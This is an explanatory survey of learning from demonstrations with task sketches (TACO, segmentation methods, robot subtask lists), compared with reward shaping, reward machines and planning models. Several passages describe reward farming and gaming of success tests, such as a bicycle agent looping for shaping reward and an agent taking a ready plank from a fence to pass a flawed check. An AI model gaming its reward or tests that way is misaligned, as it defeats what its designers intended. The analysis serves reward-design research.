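Labelling every moment of a recording by hand is slow, and writing a sketch is much less work. Someone can watch an agent make a plank and write "get wood, use toolshed" beside the recording, without marking when the agent moves from one step to the next. The recording shows the individual actions in each step, which a learner with only sketches has to find by trial and error. The sketch identifies the steps and shows that this recording starts with the same step as a recording of someone making a stick.

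### Cloning and segmentation

The simplest way to learn from recordings is *behavioural cloning*, which treats them as worked examples. Each example pairs a state with the action the demonstrator took there, and training adjusts the policy to maximise

Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The agent needs no reward or practice, but a small mistake can take it into a state that no recording contains. Its predictions get worse there and lead to further mistakes. *TACO*, which trains agents from recordings and sketches, reduces this problem by adding noise while the demonstrator acts, so that the recordings also show how to recover.

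Cloning a whole task gives one policy for that task. Learning a reusable subpolicy for "get wood" requires identifying which stretch of each recording belongs to that symbol, which is the *segmentation* problem. There are 969 ways to cut a 20-step recording into four stretches, and about 1.3 million ways to cut a 200-step one.

The designer can divide a demonstration into segments by hand. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) describes this process for a robot that memorises a sequence of colours and presses the matching buttons. People divided each annotated recording into eight segments, each with a start frame, an end frame and a written label. A program checked the segments for gaps and overlaps, and the researchers inspected them alongside three camera views and the robot's movements.

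A sketch saves the most work when many recordings show the same task. Suppose a designer has 500 recordings each of making a bed, an axe and shears. Three sketches with 12 entries in total cover all 1,500 recordings. Segmenting the recordings by hand would take 4,500 cuts, because the steps end at different times in each one.

### How TACO finds the cuts

TACO learns the cuts and the subpolicies together. As in the method of Andreas and colleagues, each symbol has its own subpolicy, which can choose STOP. The recordings contain no STOP actions, so the learner has to infer them. For any way of cutting a recording, it can calculate how likely the current subpolicies are to stop at those points and take the recorded actions. Training maximises the sum over all possible cuts:

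p(sketch, actions | states) = Σ_ζ p(ζ | states) · Πₜ π_ζₜ(aₜ | sₜ)

Here ζ is one way of cutting the recording, and ζₜ is the symbol it makes active at time t. p(ζ | states) is the product of the probabilities of stopping, or not stopping, at each step.

Many cuts have the same beginning, so the learner doesn't need to add them up one by one. It fills in a table in which αₜ(l) is the total probability of the first t actions over all cuts that put the agent at position l of the sketch at time t:

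α₁(1) = π₁(a₁ | s₁), and α₁(l) = 0 for every later position

αₜ(l) = π_l(aₜ | sₜ) · [αₜ₋₁(l−1) · π_(l−1)(STOP | sₜ) + αₜ₋₁(l) · (1 − π_l(STOP | sₜ))]

The agent can be at position l either because the previous subpolicy has just stopped or because the current one has not stopped. The bracket adds these two possibilities. The entry for the last time step and the last symbol is the sum over all cuts. For 200 steps and four symbols, the table has 800 entries.

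Suppose a recording with the sketch "get wood, use toolshed" has three actions: the agent uses the tree, moves right and uses the toolshed. The cut comes after either the first or the second action. Partly trained subpolicies might give these probabilities:

| Recorded action | Its probability under "get wood" | Its probability under "use toolshed" | "Get wood" stops just before it | "Use toolshed" stops just before it |
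|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the tree | 0.6 | – | – | – |
| Move right | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | – |
| Use the toolshed | – | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The agent always begins with "get wood", so α₁(1) is 0.6. At the second action, the total is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.036 for the case where "get wood" is still active, and 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the case where "use toolshed" has taken over. The third action must belong to "use toolshed", so the final entry is 0.6 × (0.036 × 0.5 + 0.21 × 0.9) ≈ 0.124.

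About 91% of this total comes from the earlier cut, so in the next update the move to the right counts as an example for "use toolshed" with weight 0.91 and for "get wood" with weight 0.09. If the update raises the probability of moving right under "use toolshed" from 0.5 to 0.7, the first weight rises to 0.94. The cuts and the subpolicies improve each other this way, but the learner can settle on a bad cut too early. TACO counters this by randomly switching off parts of the network that decides when to stop, which makes the learner try other cuts during training.

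### Results in four domains

*TACO* compares this method with one that segments the demonstrations first. The other method uses a technique from speech recognition to train a network that predicts the active symbol at each time step. It then picks the most likely segment boundaries and applies behavioral cloning to each segment separately. The table shows the percentage of time steps that each method assigned to the correct symbol.

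| Domain | TACO | Segment first, simple network | Segment first, recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting coloured points on a plane | 95.3 | 89.0 | 80.0 |
| Crafting | 95.6 | 41.4 | 57.1 |
| Dialling a PIN with a robot arm | 99.8 | 90.1 | 93.4 |
| Dialling from camera images | 99.0 | 84.6 | 48.8 |

The paper's appendix gives different figures for the third row: 98.9, 31.4 and 28.6. The low figures for segmenting first are more plausible because, according to the paper, bad alignment kept those agents from pressing even one correct key. Rivera, Popek and colleagues (2021), in *PICO*, also measured 31% and 29% for the same two methods.

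Fairly accurate cuts can still produce bad policies. The simple network assigned 89% of the time steps correctly on the plane, but its agents performed poorly. Just before and just after a switch, the agent is in almost the same place but heads in different directions, so a few misassigned steps give a subpolicy contradictory examples. TACO does not commit to a single cut, so this problem affects it less.

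Demonstrations don't rule out reasoning shortcuts, since the subpolicies could divide the work in an unintended way and still predict every action. The learner evidently didn't do this often in the crafting experiment, where 95.6% of the time steps were correct.

In two domains, the test sketches were new and longer than any in training. The agent on the plane trained on three destinations and had to visit four. The robot arm trained on four-digit PINs and had to dial five digits on a standard keypad, a layout that never appeared in its recordings. The segment-first agents completed no PINs. TACO's success fell as the PINs got longer, as expected when each digit adds a chance to fail, but it fell more slowly than that of subpolicies cloned from correctly segmented recordings.

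Training on correct segments should set an upper limit on performance, and on the plane TACO approached that limit as the number of recordings grew. On the dialling task, TACO exceeded it with 1,000 and 1,200 recordings. The paper attributes this to TACO considering many cuts, which exposes each subpolicy to more examples and so prevents overfitting. As evidence, it reports that subpolicies trained on correct segments reached 97.3% when used to segment new recordings, compared with 99.8% for TACO. But the appendix gives 98.7% and 98.9%, which hardly differ.

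*TACO* also claims to match full segmentation "at a small fraction of the labelling cost", but its experiments used recordings produced by controllers and a trained agent, and didn't measure how long a person would take to write the sketches or mark the segment boundaries.

### Segmentation without a sketch

A learner may be able to find the cuts between subtasks from the recordings alone. *Learning Task Decomposition with Ordered Memory Policy Network* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) presents a network with three levels of memory. It rewrites the lowest level often and keeps the higher levels for longer. When a subtask ends, the network tends to rewrite a higher level, so these rewrites indicate the cuts. It learns this through behavioural cloning, with an extra "done" action at the end of each recording that encourages it to use the higher levels.

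The experiments used the dialling task and recordings of making beds, axes and shears in a crafting world. The agent saw the whole map in one version of the crafting world and only a window around itself in another. The table shows the percentage of time steps assigned to the correct symbol, averaged over five runs. *CompILE* (2018) is an earlier method that segments recordings without sketches.

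| Method | Sketch | Crafting, full view | Crafting, partial view | Dialling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered Memory Policy Network | No | 93 | 84 | 87 |
| CompILE | No | 86 | 54 | 45 |
| Ordered Memory Policy Network | Yes | 97 | 72 | 82 |
| TACO | Yes | 90 | 66 | 98 |

Adding the sketch improved the new network's accuracy by four points with the full view, but reduced it by 12 with the partial view and by five on the dialling task. The improvement is doubtful, because when Lu and colleagues tried four other memory sizes and depths, the sketch changed accuracy with the full view by at most one point. It still reduced accuracy by 10 to 14 points with the partial view and by two to six on the dialling task.

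Lu and colleagues suggest that the cause is their "very trivial" use of the sketch as an extra input attached to the observation. Andreas and colleagues' joint learner also received the sketch as an input and gained little from it. TACO instead uses the sketch to decide which subpolicies can be active, and it reached 98% on the dialling task. This supports the explanation, although TACO also did badly with the partial view, possibly because its subpolicies had no memory of earlier observations.

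The result without a sketch, 93%, also depends on the user specifying the number of subtasks. Lu and colleagues supplied the correct number, four for all three crafting tasks. With the full view, a combined score for missed and false cuts fell from 95 to 81 when they asked for three subtasks, but only to 92 when they asked for five. The network also doesn't name the segments, so a designer can't ask for "get wood" in a new task without first working out which segments show it.

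Lu and colleagues found that the agent needed the sketch to carry out the crafting tasks. Nothing else indicated whether it should make a bed, an axe or shears. With the sketch and the full view, even a simple network without memory succeeded almost every time. A label such as "bed" would presumably have been enough for three familiar tasks, but a label contains no information about how to do a new one.

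There is better evidence that the names themselves can help with segmentation. On a simulated reaching task, *CompILE* found almost perfect cuts when it was trained with the subtask names, and often missed the exact cuts without them. According to *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026), CompILE tends to learn redundant skills tied to particular locations, and needs to know the number of segments and their average length.

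Rivera and colleagues also segment recordings without a sketch, but start with a library of existing subpolicies. At each time step, their network estimates which subpolicy best explains the recorded action. It labelled 96% of time steps correctly for a robot that reached for, grasped and lifted a block, compared with 74% for TACO. On the dialling task, it labelled 65% correctly and TACO 47%, even though random guessing gives about 10% without a sketch and 25% with one.

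The results from Rivera and colleagues aren't a fair test of whether sketches help, because they trained their library on correctly labelled segments, which contain far more information than a sketch. They also measured only 47% for TACO, while Lu and colleagues measured 98% with their own version. Rivera and colleagues' method made many of its errors at the start of a key press, when the arm's position doesn't yet show which key is next, and a sketch supplies that information.

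### Recordings without actions

A video shows the results of the demonstrator's actions but not the actions, so behavioural cloning is impossible. In the method of Mu and colleagues, described earlier for the crafting world, the agent instead tries actions until each observation matches the recording, using the sketch to guess which actions will repeat. Suppose the sketch is "1, 2, 1, 3, 1" and the first five correct actions are e, f, g, e, f. Symbol 1 might stand for "e, f" and symbol 2 for "g", or symbol 1 for "e" and symbol 2 for "f, g". The agent keeps track of these possibilities and first tries the actions suggested by the one that would save the most time.

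Mu and colleagues also tested the method on playing 64 notes of a Bach prelude and on the steps of CPR. The table gives the average number of episodes the agent needed:

| Task | Sketch | No sketch, but looks for repetition | Ignores repetition | Sketch with correct cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano | 405 | 392 | 539 | 206 |
| CPR | 319 | 286 | 2,005 | 455 |

Looking for repetition helped greatly with CPR, but the agent didn't need a sketch to find it. Knowing the correct cuts halved the time for the piano piece, so a large part of the difficulty there was matching the sketch to the notes. For CPR, the correct cuts were less useful than looking for repetition freely, probably because each subtask also contains repetition. The method works only when the same actions always lead to the same observations.

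Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, turn a video into a reward. Comparing individual frames isn't enough, because the agent may move at a different speed from the demonstrator. They show that one common way of matching frames can give the same reward for visiting the subgoals in reverse order, and that another lets the agent wait at an intermediate subgoal. Their own reward depends on how well the agent has covered the frames in order:

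Kⱼ(t) = the larger of Kⱼ(t−1) and Mⱼ(t) × Kⱼ₋₁(t)

Here Kⱼ(t) measures how well the agent has covered the first j frames by time t, and Mⱼ(t) measures how closely its current view matches frame j. As in TACO, credit for one item depends on progress through the earlier ones. The reward at time t is the coverage of all frames but the last, multiplied by the match with the last frame.

On ten simulated robot tasks with badly timed videos, agents trained with this reward averaged 0.50 of the expert's return, compared with 0.11 for the best frame-matching method. The agents still had to practise for a million steps. Each video frame works like a sketch symbol that comes with a picture of its meaning. Unlike a sketch learner, the agent earns more reward for following the frames in order.

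### Annotating a tenth of the recordings

The designer may not need a sketch for every recording. *Skill Induction and Planning with Latent Language* (Sharma, Torralba and Andreas, 2022) used household tasks such as heating an egg, and only about 2,000 of its 21,000 training examples had step-by-step descriptions. The descriptions were in ordinary English instead of a fixed vocabulary, and they didn't mark where each step began. The learner repeatedly cut the recordings into steps, described the steps in recordings that had no descriptions, and retrained its policies on the result.

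The learner predicted the correct actions for 56% of subtasks with a tenth of the descriptions and 58% with all of them. Training on the annotated recordings alone gave 52%. Giving the learner the correct cuts raised the score to 65%, so on this task the missing cuts seem to have lowered the score more than the missing descriptions did. Without a language model trained beforehand on ordinary text, the score with a tenth of the descriptions was 49%.

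Despite good scores on subtasks, the agent completed no full tasks by itself, mainly because it had to explore the house to find objects and the recordings didn't show any exploration. Only 13% of its navigation attempts succeeded. With a separate navigation module it completed 15.5% of tasks, and with a planner that had full information about the house it completed 40.4%. Cloning can't teach a step such as "find an egg" without demonstrations of it, even if the sketch names that step.

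### Lists of subtasks in recent robot learning

*Cortex* (2026) uses recordings and ordered lists of subtask names to train a real robot. For each frame, a program measures how typical the robot's movement and camera images are of each subtask. It then chooses the cuts that best fit these measurements and the required order, with penalties for unusual segment lengths and for cutting while the robot is moving quickly. *Cortex* segments the recordings before training, which worked badly in the experiments of *TACO*, but it has more information to work with. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, also suggests rough cuts for some recordings.

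A policy trained on about ten hours of such data carried out one named subtask at a time. A second model chose the next subtask and kept a written record of completed ones. The robot succeeded in 65% of 20 attempts at a 14-step chemistry procedure and 55% of 20 attempts at a 14-step washing task. Policies that received only the overall instruction never succeeded, and often repeated steps because they lost track of their progress. When a person chose the subtasks instead of the model, the success rates were 75% and 70%. A rate of 75% over 14 steps corresponds to about 98% per step, so each subpolicy has to be very reliable before a long list of subtasks is useful.

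Other recent methods use models to produce the labels that a designer once had to write. *Differentiate-and-Inject* (2026) cuts a recording wherever the robot's gripper grasps or releases something, then has a model choose a label for each piece from a fixed list. *PDRVLA* (2026) automatically labels 78 million frames, which would be impractical to label by hand. *Multi-Granularity Language-Guided Imitation Learning via Instruction Decomposition* (2026) trains the robot's network to predict, as an auxiliary task, which of four stages the robot is in.

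Some cues for segmentation require no list. *Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations* (2025) looks for moments when the next action suddenly becomes hard for a trained model to predict. *Gaze-Guided Task Decomposition for Imitation Learning in Robotic Manipulation* (2025) uses the human operator's eye movements. Across three tasks, it divided 279 of 280 recordings the same way as the majority for that task. This shows consistency, but the segments still need names before a designer can reorder them.

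A list also imposes an order that the task may not require. *Tri-Manual Visuomotor Imitation Learning of Robot Policies* (2026) instead uses a model to generate a draft of which subtasks must precede others, which a researcher then corrects. A robot with three arms can then do independent steps at the same time, even though the operator demonstrated them one after another.

### Demonstrations, sketches or both

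The choice between these specifications depends mainly on whether it is easier to demonstrate a task or to detect its completion.

| | Demonstrations alone | Sketches alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer provides | Recordings of each task | A sketch and a reward for each task | Recordings with sketches |
| Need for a reward | None for cloning | A task reward | None for cloning |
| Surpassing the demonstrator | Unlikely with cloning | No demonstrator to limit the agent | Unlikely with cloning |
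| New sequences of known steps | Difficult without named segments | Possible from a new sketch | Possible from a new sketch |

Recorded demonstrations can replace a great deal of practice. Lu and colleagues trained on 1,500 recordings of three crafting tasks, whereas Andreas and colleagues' sketch learner needed about three million episodes for ten tasks. The tasks and methods differ, but the gap is large enough to matter for a real robot, which can't practise millions of times. However, making recordings requires someone who can already do the task, and TACO needed about a thousand recordings to do well at dialling.

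A recording can also show preferences that the task reward leaves out. If the designer wants the agent to avoid a particular square, a demonstrator can walk around it, and a cloned policy will tend to do the same. However, the recording doesn't show whether the detour was deliberate, so the agent may also copy accidental habits.

A cloned agent rarely outperforms its demonstrator. If the demonstrator makes an unnecessary trip, the agent learns to make it too, whereas learning from a reward encourages an agent to find the shorter route. A designer can combine the two by using cloning to get a working policy and then improving it with a reward. Lu and colleagues note that many successful reinforcement learning systems began with imitation.

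The evidence for reusing steps is strongest where the steps are nearly interchangeable. In *TACO*'s tests with longer sketches, the agent could visit the points or press the digits in any order, and each step was much the same whatever came before it. Crafting is harder because the agent may start the same step with different items in its inventory. *TACO* tested crafting on new maps but not with new sketches, so it didn't repeat the zero-shot test in which the sketch learner of Andreas and colleagues had to make a bed.

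## Sketches compared with reward engineering

A designer who has no recordings can still guide the agent through the reward. Suppose the task is to make a plank in the five-by-five grid, with a toolshed in place of the workshop, so that the shortest route again takes 14 actions. A designer using a sketch writes "get wood, use toolshed" and gives a reward of 1 for the plank, while a designer using reward engineering starts from the same reward and adds to it or rewrites it.

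### A bonus for wood

The obvious addition is a bonus of 0.1 for picking up wood. Suppose the tree never runs out and the agent can carry any number of pieces. Each further "use" at the tree then earns another 0.1, and the agent doesn't have to put the wood down first, as it did in the earlier example. With γ = 0.9, staying at the tree until the episode ends gives a return of about 0.66, while the intended route, with one bonus and one plank, gives 0.32. Making the plank gives the higher return only if the bonus is below about 0.043, and that limit would be lower if the toolshed were further away.

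Reward farming is collecting a bonus repeatedly instead of finishing the task. Randløv and Alstrøm described a case in 1998 with an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. Their shaping reward looked reasonable, but the agent rode in a loop and kept collecting it.

Giving the bonus only once per episode would stop the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but the designer would have to add a record of past bonuses to the state, because the agent's square and inventory would no longer be enough to determine the reward.

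### Potential-based shaping

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a kind of bonus that the agent can't farm. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is usually higher for states closer to success. On every step, the agent receives the change in potential on top of the task reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to the height of a landscape. The agent gains by climbing and loses by coming down, so going in a circle brings no net benefit. Ng and colleagues proved that, under standard conditions, any policy optimal with this shaping reward is also optimal without it.

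For the plank, suppose the potential is 0.5 when the agent holds wood and 0 otherwise. The table compares the total reward for each action with the simple bonus.

| Action | Bonus of 0.1 per piece | Potential of 0.5 for holding wood |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the first piece | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Pick up another piece | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| Walk with wood | 0 | −0.05 |
| Drop all the wood | 0 | −0.5 |
| Make the plank | 1 | 0.5 |

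Over a whole episode, almost all of the shaping cancels out. The potential of each state counts once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. The γ in the formula ensures that both have the same discount. After T steps, the total is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Φ(s₀) depends only on where the agent starts, so no policy can change it. The other term disappears if the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every episode. The intended route then has a return of 0.25, as it did without shaping, and staying at the tree has a return of zero. The cancellation requires that the potential depend only on the state and that the formula use the agent's discount factor.

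Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, prove the stronger result that potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of all policies in tasks that continue indefinitely, as long as the policies share the same distribution of starting states. Deleting the shaping after training would therefore leave the ranking unchanged, so the shaping only guides the search, as a sketch does.

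Wiewiora shows that a Q-learning agent that receives the shaping reward makes the same updates as one that receives no shaping but starts with Φ(s) added to its Q-table. In the plank example, the designer could get the same effect by starting every entry for a state with wood at 0.5 instead of 0. The potential is thus a first guess at the value of each state, which experience later corrects. A bad guess can still slow learning. Wiewiora notes that if the starting values are too low, the time to reach a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

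Unlike a sketch, a reward-shaping potential doesn't restrict which policies the agent can represent, so it can't rule out the best one. But the designer has to write a program that detects wood in every state.

### A reward machine for planks

A reward machine puts the order of the steps into the definition of success. The one for a plank needs two transitions:

| Stage | Event reported by the labelling function | Next stage | Reward |
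|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for wood | Agent picks up wood | Carrying wood | 0 |
| Carrying wood | Agent uses the toolshed | Finished | 1 |

Any other event leaves the stage unchanged and gives no reward, so the agent gains nothing from a second piece of wood. The machine now tracks the wood, so the agent chooses its actions based on its square and the current stage.

The machine can also define the wrong task. In the crafting world, using the workbench turns wood into a stick. If the agent picks up wood, makes a stick and then uses the toolshed, this machine gives a reward of 1 even though there is no plank. The designer would have to add a transition from "carrying wood" back to "looking for wood" when the agent uses the workbench.

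Toro Icarte and colleagues adapted Q-learning to make use of the stages. Their method, QRM, keeps a separate Q-table for each stage u and updates all of them after every action:

q_u(s, a) ← q_u(s, a) + α [r + γ max q_u′(s′, a′) − q_u(s, a)]

Here r and u′ are the reward and the next stage that the machine would have produced if it had been in stage u. Suppose the agent wanders to the toolshed without any wood and chooses "use". This earns no reward in the "looking for wood" stage, but the table for "carrying wood" is updated with a reward of 1, because the same action would have finished the task at that stage. The agent can therefore learn the way to the toolshed before it has found the tree. If random behaviour finds each place once in 20 episodes, the agent needs about 20 episodes to discover each step, instead of 400 to do both in the right order.

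A sketch learner can't learn this way, because it gets no signal that using the toolshed would have been the right action at another time. Toro Icarte and colleagues also prove that tabular QRM converges to an optimal policy, which a sketch may exclude.

Rewarding each stage separately can also produce a longer route overall. In another version, Toro Icarte and colleagues trained one option for each transition, with a bonus for making that transition. The option for getting coffee went to the nearest coffee station even when a different one would have made the whole trip to the office shorter. A sketch learner is less prone to this because the policy for "get wood" is trained on the reward for the whole task. But that policy's choice of tree can't depend on whether the toolshed or the workbench comes next, so it won't always be the right one.

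Toro Icarte and colleagues can also calculate a potential for each stage from the machine, by treating every transition as a single action. The designer then doesn't have to choose the size of each bonus, but still has to write the labelling function.

### Planning models that produce rewards and plans

A planning model for the plank needs two steps:

| Step | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Get wood | None | Agent has wood |
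| Use toolshed | Agent has wood | Agent has a plank and one piece of wood fewer |

The task is then just the goal "agent has a plank", from which a planner works out "get wood, use toolshed".

*Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning* (Illanes, Yan and colleagues, 2020) uses the goal to generate a task reward and the plan to guide learning. Each step has an option, which gets its own reward when a labelling function detects that the step is complete. As with sketches, different steps can share a policy. In the paper's office world, delivering coffee and delivering mail both use the option for reaching the office, because the agent automatically hands over whatever it is carrying.

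The agents trained on four office tasks in turn, for five million steps per task. The table shows how long each agent took on the last task.

| Agent | Steps of training | Quality of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Options guided by a plan | 70,000 | About 10 steps longer than optimal |
| Same options without a plan | At least 1,800,000 | About the same, later improving to 5 steps longer |
| Q-learning | 3,850,000 | Optimal |

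The gap between the two agents with options is the best evidence for the plan's value, since both had practised the options on the three earlier tasks. Q-learning started from scratch, so comparing it with them is less fair. Only Q-learning reached the optimum, which fits the warning that hierarchies can exclude the best policy.

Illanes and colleagues relaxed the plan to keep only the necessary ordering, so the plan-guided agent could fetch the coffee or the mail first, depending on which was closer. In the crafting world, this flexible version did no better than options without a plan, while a fixed order gave reasonable results after very little training. The planning model didn't fully match that world. For example, an agent carrying wood would turn it into a plank by walking across a tool bench, even if it needed the wood for something else. Checking after each step whether the plan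 still applied helped the flexible version considerably, but its policies were still not very good.

Illanes and colleagues also added reward shaping to Q-learning and to options without a plan, and found it had little effect. This suggests that a plan can do more than shaping. It isn't direct evidence for sketches, though, because the options in these experiments had their own rewards and a sketch learner's subpolicies don't.

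Generating the task reward from a goal also has pitfalls. Illanes and colleagues warn that if other events earn positive rewards, the agent may prefer to collect those. Penalties can make the agent avoid the goal too. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1 per step adds up to a discounted total of at most 10, even if the agent never finishes. If reaching the goal required an immediate penalty of 15, the agent would do better never to reach it.

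### The cost of labelling functions

Reward machines and planning models both depend on a labelling function. Krug and Neider try to remove the work of writing one by giving the machine the raw state as input. In a symbolic reward machine, each transition has a formula called a *guard*, such as "the agent has at least one piece of wood". The machine makes the transition when the current state satisfies the guard, so the environment doesn't need to supply labels.

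The designer can write the guards or let the agent find them. In the second case, the agent begins with a one-state machine and compares the predicted rewards with those the environment gives. When they differ, the agent saves the episode and looks for a new machine that explains all saved episodes. The designer still provides either a list of possible guards or templates with gaps for the agent to fill. Krug and Neider report that their methods match existing reward machine methods and outperform learners without a machine.

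This saves real work in the crafting world, because the inventory is already a list of numbers. But the guards in the experiments use linear inequalities, which can compare coordinates or count pieces of wood but would be of little use for recognising wood in a camera image. The version that infers the machine also needs an environment that already gives the right reward.

Changing the meaning of a symbol also takes extra work. *Reinforcement Learning of Flexible Policies for Symbolic Instructions with Adjustable Mapping Specifications* (Hatanaka, Yamashina and Matsubara, 2025) describes a robot that inspects equipment. On a routine round, it can read a meter from a distance, but in an emergency it has to move closer. With a fixed labelling function, "read meter" has only one meaning, so the designer would have to retrain the robot or create a separate symbol for every distance.

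Hatanaka and colleagues instead make the required distance an input:

"read meter" is true if distance to the meter ≤ c

During training, they vary c as well as the instructions, so the policy learns to meet different standards. They start with instructions that contain few symbols and add longer ones as the robot improves, much as Andreas and colleagues do with sketches. In simulation, their method did better than other methods that train one policy for many tasks. The designer still has to write the test for each symbol, but can change the test's threshold later without retraining the policy.

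A sketch has no threshold to adjust, so a designer who wants "get wood" to mean five pieces instead of one can only express this through a task reward that requires five pieces.

### How people design rewards

Experts often fail to avoid the danger of a badly chosen bonus. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 24 practitioners how they had designed their most recent reward function, and 92% said by trial and error. They then observed 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, as they designed a reward function for a task on a small grid.

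The grid has food in one corner and water in another. The agent should avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. The participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings, and a reward for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

A reward of 1 for every step without hunger would have worked with any of the available algorithms, but 97% of participants added shaping. Their final rewards led to the right behaviour for 83% of them when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but for only 47% when they were in opposite corners, so more than half had written a reward that failed to specify the task.

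One participant, who knew the field, made the same mistake as in the bonus for wood. They set the reward at −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. The agent gets 0.3 on almost every step there, while a trip to the food risks a long walk back at −1 per step.

Booth and colleagues trace many of these errors to how participants thought about reward. They found that 83% set rewards according to how good they judged each situation to be, while only 30% mentioned that the agent adds up rewards over time. Even when each judgment is sensible, an agent can accumulate more reward by staying in a mediocre situation than by leaving it.

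The rewards also tended to suit a particular learning algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and chose one that worked in at least the easier layouts, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate experiment with 5,196 reward functions, changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 reordered them almost completely. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean they were identical. Trial and error can therefore produce a reward that stops working when someone changes the algorithm or its settings.

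Later studies tested whether feedback helps. Muslimani and colleagues' 2025 paper introduces a score that compares a reward function with an expert's preferences between pairs of episodes. If there are no ties, the score is

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

A reward that agrees with the expert on 12 of 15 pairs therefore scores (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. In a study with 11 practitioners, seeing this score made them 41% more successful at choosing rewards that led to good policies than seeing only the reward functions did.

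However, choosing a reward is easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate, to set eight weights in the reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Five saw the return of each example episode, and six also saw the score. Agents trained on the first group's rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts, compared with 63% for the second group's. The groups were so small that the size of the improvement is very uncertain, but 20% is a poor result for trained people who were given the right eight components and only had to weight them. Both groups also put in considerable effort, changing the weights about 50 times on average without the score and 44 times with it.

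These studies show that adding guidance to a reward is risky even for experts, largely because it changes a definition of success that was already adequate. They don't show that sketches are easier to get right, because no participants wrote sketches.

### Rewards written by language models

A designer can also have a language model write the reward, but someone must then check whether it works, usually by training an agent on it. Most reward design tools, including those that use language models, require too much training for an interactive session, so Muslimani and colleagues compared weights in the 2026 study using only recorded episodes. No participant could have finished in one sitting if each of the 44 to 50 adjustments had needed its own training run.

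Deciding between competing aims is also hard to automate. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) describes reward design as still largely restricted to experts. It proposes a procedure that turns a task described in ordinary language into a weighted sum of reward terms. The procedure sets the weights using preferences, which may still come from a human expert.

Faster reward writing could even make farming more common. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, notes that every extra shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit. This is true whether a person or a model wrote the term. The survey adds that sparse rewards have the advantage of leaving the agent free to find solutions nobody expected, such as a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo. A sketch gives up some of that freedom because it fixes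 the order of the steps.

Language models can also write the tasks and the tests for success. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a model generate 500 practice websites with 6,842 tasks, such as placing an order. Only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed. Some sites lacked a necessary button, and some tests required a result that no sequence of actions could produce. Using GPT-4 once as a checker raised the figure to 70.4%, and a longer process of checks and repairs raised it to 94.8%.

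### Progress rewards for software agents

Zhang and colleagues used the repaired websites to train an agent, with rewards for progress as well as success. A website's database records what has happened, so a program can check intermediate steps reliably. For an order, it might check whether the agent has opened the right product page, put the product in the basket and created the order. The agent's progress Ψ(s) is the weighted share of these conditions that are true, and the reward for each step is

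r = success + α[Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s)] − β × rejected change − η

Success counts as 1 when the agent completes the task. η is a small penalty for each step, and β is the penalty for attempting a change that the website's rules don't allow. The agent observes the page but not the database, so these checks affect only the reward.

The progress term looks like potential-based shaping but lacks the discount factor γ, so shaping's guarantee no longer holds exactly if the agent discounts later rewards. Suppose α is 1, the three conditions count equally and γ is 0.9. The agent earns 1/3 for putting the product in the basket and loses 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.3 for taking it out on the next step. It therefore gains about 0.03 each time it does this, unless a penalty of more than about 0.018 per step outweighs the gain. With γ in the formula, it would gain 0.3 and lose 0.3.

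The experiment compared the full method with versions that lacked one component:

| Version | Tasks that are possible | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.8% | 58.7% |
| No progress rewards | 94.8% | 42.6% |
| No check that tasks are possible | 75.6% | 38.5% |

Progress rewards raised the success rate by 16 points, so they are clearly useful when a program can verify each step. Removing the check on the tasks had a slightly larger effect, lowering the success rate by 20 points. A sketch such as "find product, add to basket, place order" might provide some of the benefit of progress rewards, but it couldn't help with an order that the website can't accept.

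### What a sketch replaces

All of these methods can specify a plank, but they ask for different tests and affect the task in different ways.

| Method | Steps the designer must detect, besides the finished plank | Effect on which policy is best |
|---|---|---|
| Sketch | None | None |
| Simple bonus | Picking up wood | Can change it |
| Potential-based shaping | Holding wood | None, if the conditions hold |
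| Reward machine | Picking up wood, using the toolshed | The machine defines it |
| Planning model | Having wood | The goal defines it |

A sketch can replace the bonus for wood without giving the agent a new reward to collect over and over. The sketch learner of Andreas and colleagues does benefit from the rewards for short tasks, but it can't collect them while doing a longer task. For example, making planks earns nothing when the task is to make a bed.

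The task still needs a test for a finished plank, and the sketch can't correct a flawed test. Suppose the test only checks whether the agent has a plank, and the agent can take one from a fence near the starting point. Taking that plank is faster than making one, so it earns a higher return. The agent could still follow the sketch by ending "get wood" immediately and using the "use toolshed" subpolicy to go to the fence. Sharing that subpolicy with other tasks might make this solution harder to find, but it would still earn a higher return than making a plank.

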